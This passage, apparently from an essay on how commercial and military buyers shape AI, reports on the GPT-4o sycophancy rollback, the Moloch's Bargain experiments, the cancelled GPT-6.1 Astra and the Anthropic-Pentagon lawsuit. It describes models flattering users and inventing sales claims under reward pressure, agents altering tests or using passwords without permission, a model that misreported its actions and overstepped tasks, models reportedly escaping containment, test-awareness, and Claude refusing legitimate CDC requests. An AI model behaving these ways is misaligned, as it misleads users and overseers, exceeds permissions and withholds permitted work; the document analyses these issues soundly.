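Commercial aims can shape a model through training even if the company does not change its network design. Customers' wishes must first influence what the company rewards in training, and those rewards must then change what the model does for users. Researchers can study the effect of rewards by training models themselves. The influence of customers is harder to observe because companies seldom publish what they reward. The best evidence comes from a mistake that OpenAI had to explain publicly.

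### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many had started to ask it for very personal advice, a use the company says it had not made a priority at the time.

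OpenAI trained GPT-4o in much the same way as InstructGPT. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then received rewards for its own. The reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

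A small change in the weights can be enough. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The frank answer scores higher when *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still gives the frank answer a higher score.

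The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before its release liked it. Some staff who tested it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. User approval was both a reward in training and a reason to release the model, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that the same preference had helped to cause.

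By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for flattery and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a future release, even when user trials look good.

This is good evidence that users' preferences can enter the reward and change a model's behaviour, although it comes from the company's own early assessment. It is weaker evidence about the profit motive, because approval is different from revenue and a charity running a chatbot with the same two buttons could have made the same mistake. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, despite the favourable trial. But this flattery was conspicuous, and a milder kind that pleased users without embarrassing the company might have lasted much longer.

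### Training models to win an audience

The Stanford researchers Batu El and James Zou tested the effect of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 fictional people, who compared two messages, explained their thoughts and chose one.

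El and Zou trained each model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts, which usually made it more successful. They then asked a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for false or misleading claims in its messages. The second version gave these results:

| Job and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
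|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model invented a soft silicone material that the product description did not mention. Populist language in the campaign statements increased from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. El and Zou count this increase as misalignment, but a populist candidate might want such language.

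The paper's abstract makes these effects look larger than they are. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Two of its three headline comparisons also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another.

Most of Llama's gain in sales must have come from something other than the false claims that GPT-4o detected. After training, 2.6% of its pitches were misleading. Half of these would have won by chance, so even if all of them had won, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in its win rate. A company could therefore have thrown out all the misleading pitches and kept most of the extra sales. This is encouraging, but a company that didn't care about misleading customers would have no commercial reason to look for these pitches.

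Simulated customers are also a poor guide to what happens after a sale. A real buyer may know that a claim is false, return the product or leave a bad review, and a company that trained its model on those outcomes would teach it something different. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This closely matches the simulation, but the people had no chance to find out whether the pitches were true, so it shows only that the pitches appealed to them.

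The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the fictional people by age, income and education instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell by about 6%. The experiment supports the claim that training for success can make models less honest, but gives little idea of how often this happens in commercial products.

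El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's paid service, which rejected the election job because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to make sales or get attention on social media.

### Work that a program can check

Software work, a major source of revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, is also unusually convenient for training models, because a program can check the result. Developers can give a model a coding task with a set of tests, let it make many attempts, and reward those that pass. Judging a business strategy or advice about a marriage takes much longer, and people may disagree about the answer.

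Customers will also pay for a model that can work alone for hours, since every interruption takes up an engineer's time. Long tasks leave little room for error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. Developers therefore have good reason to train on whole tasks and reward the final result, so that the model also learns to notice its mistakes and recover from them.

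Companies advertise progress on tasks such as operating a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These figures show what OpenAI wants customers to notice, but they are only indirect evidence of what it rewards in training.

Revenue only partly explains this emphasis. Companies also train their models heavily on mathematics, which has few paying customers but is easy to check. If revenue alone set the training targets, developers would put less effort into mathematics and more into the many kinds of valuable office work that are hard to check. A grant-funded laboratory would probably also train on code, though it might have less reason to make its models work for hours without supervision.

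Rewarding a model for the final result can teach it to take shortcuts. It may pass a test by changing the test, or finish a job by using a password without permission. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company, which compares AI models, runs 1,117 business tasks and then has a program inspect the state of the databases. This inspection can confirm that an agent updated the right customer's record, but might not reveal that it also read a hundred others.

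Better tests can reduce the problem, and business customers have reason to want them. Artificial Analysis' AutomationBench-AA, listed in the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), counts only objectives that an agent completes without breaking its guardrails. A test of legal work gives no credit for a document that contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement. OpenAI published scores on versions of both tests when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If companies compete on such tests, commercial demand could make agents more careful as well as more independent.

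### Advertising in chatbots

Each question a subscriber asks costs the company money, while someone who sees advertisements brings in more revenue the longer they stay. Advertising therefore gives a company a motive to reward its model for keeping people talking.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it did not optimise for the time people spent in ChatGPT. In February Anthropic said it would keep advertisements out of its chatbot, Claude. This promise was easier for Anthropic to make because it depends more than OpenAI on corporate customers.

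Outsiders could check whether advertisers influence particular answers by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for the time users spend is much harder to check. If OpenAI trained a model to encourage longer conversations, subscribers who never saw an advertisement could be using the same model, so comparing accounts would show no difference. Researchers would have to compare successive models instead, and OpenAI changes many other things between models that could also explain a difference.

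Advertising could also influence answers without new training. Petrova and Burden found that models given commercial instructions would lie about medical risks, so a company could favour an advertiser by adding a line to the model's instructions. OpenAI has promised not to let this happen and would risk losing its subscribers' trust if it broke that promise. Neither company's announcement is evidence that advertising has changed how a model behaves.

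### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with little human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

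NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. Customers who pay for finished work want this improvement. But a model that has learned to keep going when blocked may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to overcome. Commercial demand would then lead directly to risky behaviour, although the two changes in GPT-6.1 Astra may have had separate causes.

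The cancellation shows that a leading company can hold back a model it had planned to sell, even with rivals close behind. It came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that since July two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another had got into an Australian health database. Federal regulators had opened an investigation over the summer, and OpenAI had just paused some training with external tools. Without that pressure, it might have released the same model.

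Customers would also have disliked these faults, because an engineer cannot safely leave an agent alone for hours if its final report may be false. The decision therefore fits two explanations about equally well. OpenAI may have put safety ahead of sales, or the market may reward alignment, as the optimists argue. A better test of the company's discretion would be how it handled a model that customers loved and that harmed only other people.

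Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the balance is hard to get right. On GDPx, a test of professional work, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave it 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz doubts that such scores measure alignment well. He found the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user wanted. He also reports that most feedback was negative. At Every, a company of about 30 people, nobody who tried the model switched back to it, partly because it stopped too soon on long coding jobs.

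OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company would prioritize making its next models nicer to work with. Customers' experience evidently influences what OpenAI works on. Whether this improves the models depends on how the company measures "nice". Measuring whether the model understood the request would have very different effects from counting thumbs-up clicks again.

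### How often models guess

If commercial demand left companies little choice, models sold to the same customers should behave in similar ways. Artificial Analysis has tested one kind of behaviour in many of them: what they do when they do not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and calculates

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered).

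The company calls this the "hallucination rate". It leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means 236 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% means 16.

The rates differ greatly between companies and have also changed quickly:

| Company | Earlier models | Models released in autumn 2026 |
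|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 88%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Gemini 4 Argon 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 86%, GPT-5.6 Sol 92% | GPT-6 Astra 51%, GPT-6.2 Astra 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 36% | Claude Opus 5.5 50% |

The rates for Gemini 4 come from Artificial Analysis, which also reported those for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The older rates come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences between the two columns may not be meaningful, but this change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

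Ordinary tests give developers a reason to let models guess, because a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses nothing. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, also gives a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Under that score, a model with probability *p* of being right gains an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is above one half. But in the firm's overall index, which buyers are more likely to look at, accuracy counts for 10% and not guessing for 5%.

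Companies can evidently reduce guessing without making their models less useful. OpenAI cut the guessing rate of its models from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had one of the lowest rates and also led the overall index.

The range from 4% to 59% suggests that the market leaves companies considerable freedom for now, though companies may not have chosen their rates. OpenAI may have wanted a lower rate and not known how to get it, or may have focused on coding because its customers cared more about it. Buyers may also be slow to notice guessing. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggests that a low rate could become a selling point with governments and institutions. If it does, other companies should follow Google within a few releases.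 If the rates stay far apart even after buyers start to compare them, companies' own priorities or abilities probably matter more than demand.

### Safety research with a deadline

Demand could influence safety research too. Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside a neural network to try to work out how it produces its answers. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain networks completely and concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

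Part of the reasoning is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Another part is that Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools on models in use, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change about a year earlier. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a "more pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose tasks that test whether their methods help with safety problems in current models. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Such awareness is a serious safety problem, since a model that behaves well only during tests would look safe until its release, but studying it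 is not an obvious way to increase sales.

Commercial pressure may have led two competing companies to shift to shorter-term research, but they may also have been responding to the same disappointing results. Or both teams may expect very powerful AI within a few years, in which case a full explanation that took ten years would arrive too late. Researchers at universities and charities know about the same results and forecasts but have no models to sell. If they make the same change, commercial pressure is unlikely to be the main cause.

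Even if the reasons are purely technical, the choice leaves research undone that companies have little incentive to take up. Anthropic can use a monitor as soon as it works, but a general theory of neural networks, once published, would help its rivals almost as much as Anthropic. Academics could continue the work on open models, though with less computing power and usually no access to the inner workings of the most advanced systems.

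## Whether military buyers change what is built

The Pentagon once paid for most American AI research. Now it mostly buys models that companies developed for other customers, so it has less say over their design. It can still ask for changes and punish a company that refuses. It has done both with Anthropic, and the details are unusually public because their dispute went to court.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

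American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the same ceiling in 2025.

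In the autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These two restrictions were contract terms, not part of the software. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

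Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had meanwhile ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February 2026 he told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", then gave them three days to accept the clause. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which the government normally does only to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.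 Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in San Francisco, pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even if unrelated to the armed forces. Hegseth formalized the supply chain label on 3 March under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

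### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is accountability, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not Anthropic's chief executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief that the America First Policy Institute filed in support of the government. In it, the institute argues that officials who answer to the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Anthropic had offered, Michael told the court, to make exceptions if the Pentagon called at the time to ask for permission, but a commander under missile attack may not have time to do so.

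Anthropic can answer that developers know best how their models fail, and that limiting use to what is "lawful" is a weak safeguard where the law has not caught up with the technology. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

These positions are compatible as long as a company that refuses only loses the sale. The government decides which uses are lawful, the company decides what to sell, and the Pentagon buys elsewhere. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The case for compulsion would be stronger if only one company could supply something the country urgently needed, or if every company refused. But if another laboratory provides the same service, Anthropic's refusal won't protect anyone from mass surveillance, though it keeps Anthropic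 from taking part.

Until Congress settles the question by law, the limits depend largely on what each company negotiates. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress as far from passing such a law.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged each statute in a different court. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, according to Mondaq, and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. She read it as aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreements about a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

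By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it no longer defended Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this act has broader wording, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that someone can manipulate a product without a bad motive, and that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains Claude not to do certain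 tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulation of Claude's design.

The judges also had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they were persuaded by Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and by Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a military model after delivering it. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

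Both incidents look less serious in Judge Lin's order. In one, Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. On the other, the order mentions only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei then confirmed Anthropic had no objection. Still, the CDC refusals support the Pentagon in one respect. Nobody at Anthropic had meant to obstruct those researchers, but a model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse others that its developers never considered.

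The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review notes that a software company could also qualify as a risk because it can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that the government disliked.

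On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

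### What the rivals signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published much of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google followed in April. Its terms are less certain because they come from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify. However, a source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use".

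| Company | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Many national security uses, including offensive cyber operations | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic cannot see or change a model after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate domestic surveillance; no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | OpenAI runs and updates them |
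| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to existing rules, since it applies only where those rules already require human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not ban such weapons. OpenAI sets a more practical limit by providing its models only through the cloud, so the military cannot install them on a drone. A model in a data centre could still help choose targets for a drone with a working connection. Three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI strengthened its clause on surveillance to rule out deliberately tracking Americans through personal data bought from companies.

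The comparison also casts doubt on the Pentagon's explanation for its treatment of Anthropic. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more, because OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and can change them at any time. The Pentagon apparently cared more that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. OpenAI opposed the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory.

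By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, though some were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it was paying. Michael said that relying on any one partner was irresponsible, and that the new suppliers included providers of open-source models. Those models could matter more than any contract clause, because a military that holds a model's weights can retrain it without asking the developer.

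### Whether the models themselves changed

Most of these terms govern how the military may use a model and do not change the model itself. Google's safety settings are a partial exception, but companies can often adjust filters without retraining the model. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training.

The clearest evidence that a military buyer has changed a model is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that Anthropic announced before it signed the $200 million agreement. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) explains that the company built them using direct feedback from government customers. They refuse less often when working with classified material and are better at understanding intelligence documents, using languages important to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic's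 commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect a harmful request, while Claude Gov's only record a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

Military demand therefore affected the model's behaviour, through an ordinary sale and before anyone made threats. But Claude Gov is an adaptation of an existing product, and Anthropic's description doesn't suggest a different network design. A hospital might ask for similar changes so that a model would discuss drug overdoses with its doctors. Selling a separate version also lets a company satisfy the military without changing the model everyone else uses.

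A change in commercial models would be better evidence that military buyers influence the whole field. Researchers could put the same questions about weapons and surveillance to the commercial models a company released before and after it signed a military agreement. They would have to account for the company's other changes, but if models refused less often only at companies that had signed, the agreements would be a plausible cause.

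The military may not need a different kind of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that American forces relied heavily on Claude to select targets in Iran, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. They used it mainly through Maven, a system from the defence software company Palantir. Anthropic's two restrictions did not prevent this, presumably because people approved the strikes. If a model developed mostly for programmers and office workers is already this useful in war, the Pentagon has less reason to pay for research on other designs.

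### Money and law

The Pentagon's purchases are now too small to give it much influence over the leading laboratories. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, and that full amount is about 0.2% of one year's revenue at the July rate. The contract mattered more at the start, in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $5 billion and $100 million a year would have been about 2% of it.

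The supply chain label put much more at risk because it affects Anthropic's other customers. A company that works for the Pentagon has to keep Claude out of that work. According to National Law Review, some contractors will probably drop Anthropic's products altogether because they can't be sure which uses the label covers. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

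Even so, the label has not made Anthropic give in. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges' order, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The judges also saw some evidence that Anthropic had gained financially by refusing. Investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November.

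The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go beyond the two in the court record, so he may have been describing different terms or reading the two broadly.

The law therefore now gives the Pentagon more leverage over AI companies than its money does, though not enough to make a company as rich as Anthropic give in. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the appeal ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI did two months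 after the government blacklisted Anthropic, which fits this argument, but Google may simply have wanted the business.

The government is using similar powers elsewhere. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, Howard and Lerman (2026) see the government's restrictions on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as the latest sign that supply chain law is becoming an important tool. But these powers have limits. The appeal ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly.

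The government also depends on its suppliers, and an agency that needs the best available model can't easily punish the company that makes it. Breaking Defense reported in May that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software, despite Trump's order.

### Weapons that carry their own AI

Military demand is more likely to affect design when no civilian product meets the need. A drone whose radio link is jammed cannot reach a model in a data centre, so it needs one small and fast enough to run on board. OpenAI's agreement excludes this use.

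The Pentagon is setting up a command that could become a large customer for such systems. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) describes plans for it to unite the armed forces' work on drones. Under a memo of 30 November, it is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A single set of requirements from the command could steer its suppliers' research, much as DARPA's three applications did in the 1980s.

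How much a military drone command would affect AGI depends on what it buys. Software that recognises vehicles and steers a drone is narrow AI, and phone and car makers also want the small, fast models it needs. The command would affect AGI more if it paid for agents that could plan an operation, divide the work among hundreds of drones and change the plan when some were lost.

International rules might restrict this demand, but they will probably arrive after the command does. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, so they may not finish until late 2028. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be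 legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A manufacturer choosing what to develop in 2027 therefore has little reason to expect a ban.

### What China's armed forces buy

American officials often justify fewer restrictions by pointing to China, whose armed forces also buy much of their AI from civilian companies. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. It estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, though this figure is uncertain because public records leave out secret purchases. It also found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than state-owned arms makers. The contracts covered uses such as analysing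 intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance and steering autonomous vehicles. Most of the systems were narrow, as one would expect before language models became widely useful.

More recent evidence suggests that Chinese military researchers also adapt general models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's open Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. They trained the model further on military material, much as Anthropic had adapted Claude for American agencies, and kept the underlying design. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers because they already had the weights.

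## Proposals for changing the research environment

Meta's licence came too late to control how others used Llama. Most proposals for redirecting AI would intervene earlier, by changing who builds AI, what they build, which behaviour earns money, or who agrees to do the work.

### Public laboratories and computing

Governments could build AI themselves, or lend computers to researchers who have no product to sell. These measures would matter most if Hibbard was right that whoever pays for a machine chooses its rewards. Governments could also fund experiments that private laboratories have too little reason to run.

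European supporters of the idea model it on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that governments run jointly. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that Europe cannot rely on profit-seeking foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to make AI trustworthy. The plan would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on no more than five campuses, according to the think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*.

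Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a CERN for AI in February 2025, but the Commission has started much smaller. The core of its programme, RAISE, is €107 million in research grants. *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (Science|Business) reports that €30 million of this is for general-purpose models in fields such as materials science and climate change. Max Reddel argues in *The RAISE trilemma* (Centre for Future Generations) that the Commission is trying to do too many things at once and should choose between giving academics computing time, copying DARPA and building a leading laboratory. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (CESAER, 2026) that scattered computing centres cannot replace a single independent institution with long-term funding.

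Even so, computing centres are getting most of the money. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU and its member states will offer up to €10 billion for as many as seven large centres, and expect at least €20 billion more from private investors. Construction should start in 2027. The €30 billion total is about $34 billion at the exchange rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), and the five biggest American builders plan to spend up to 24 times as much in 2026 alone. Von der Leyen says "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion in investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, but the Commission has not yet proposed how to finance it.

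The gigafactories may change who owns the computers but not what runs on them. Private investors will supply two thirds of the money and want paying customers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so the chips will probably favour the same designs as elsewhere. Public ownership does not end rivalry either, since RAISE's stated aim is to outpace the United States and China.

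Whether Europe is spending enough depends on the kind of laboratory it wants. Matching the leading companies takes hundreds of thousands of chips, replaced every few years. A search for a better design than the transformer could start with far fewer, as Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments suggest. Staff would be harder to find. CERN can hire physicists because no company builds giant particle colliders, but a public AI laboratory would have to compete with company salaries. It could offer freedom to publish and to work on unfashionable ideas, which LeCun's account of Meta suggests some researchers value highly.

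### Networks without an owner

Goertzel would prefer not to rely on a central laboratory. SingularityNET, which he co-founded in 2017, is an online market where developers offer AI services and customers pay with a digital token. Services can also buy help from one another, so in principle a general system could develop from many parts without any company owning the whole. SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling tokens in December 2017, and it supports Hyperon, the successor to Goertzel's OpenCog.

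Computing power is the main obstacle. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, and ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using computers spread over three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 300 times as many.

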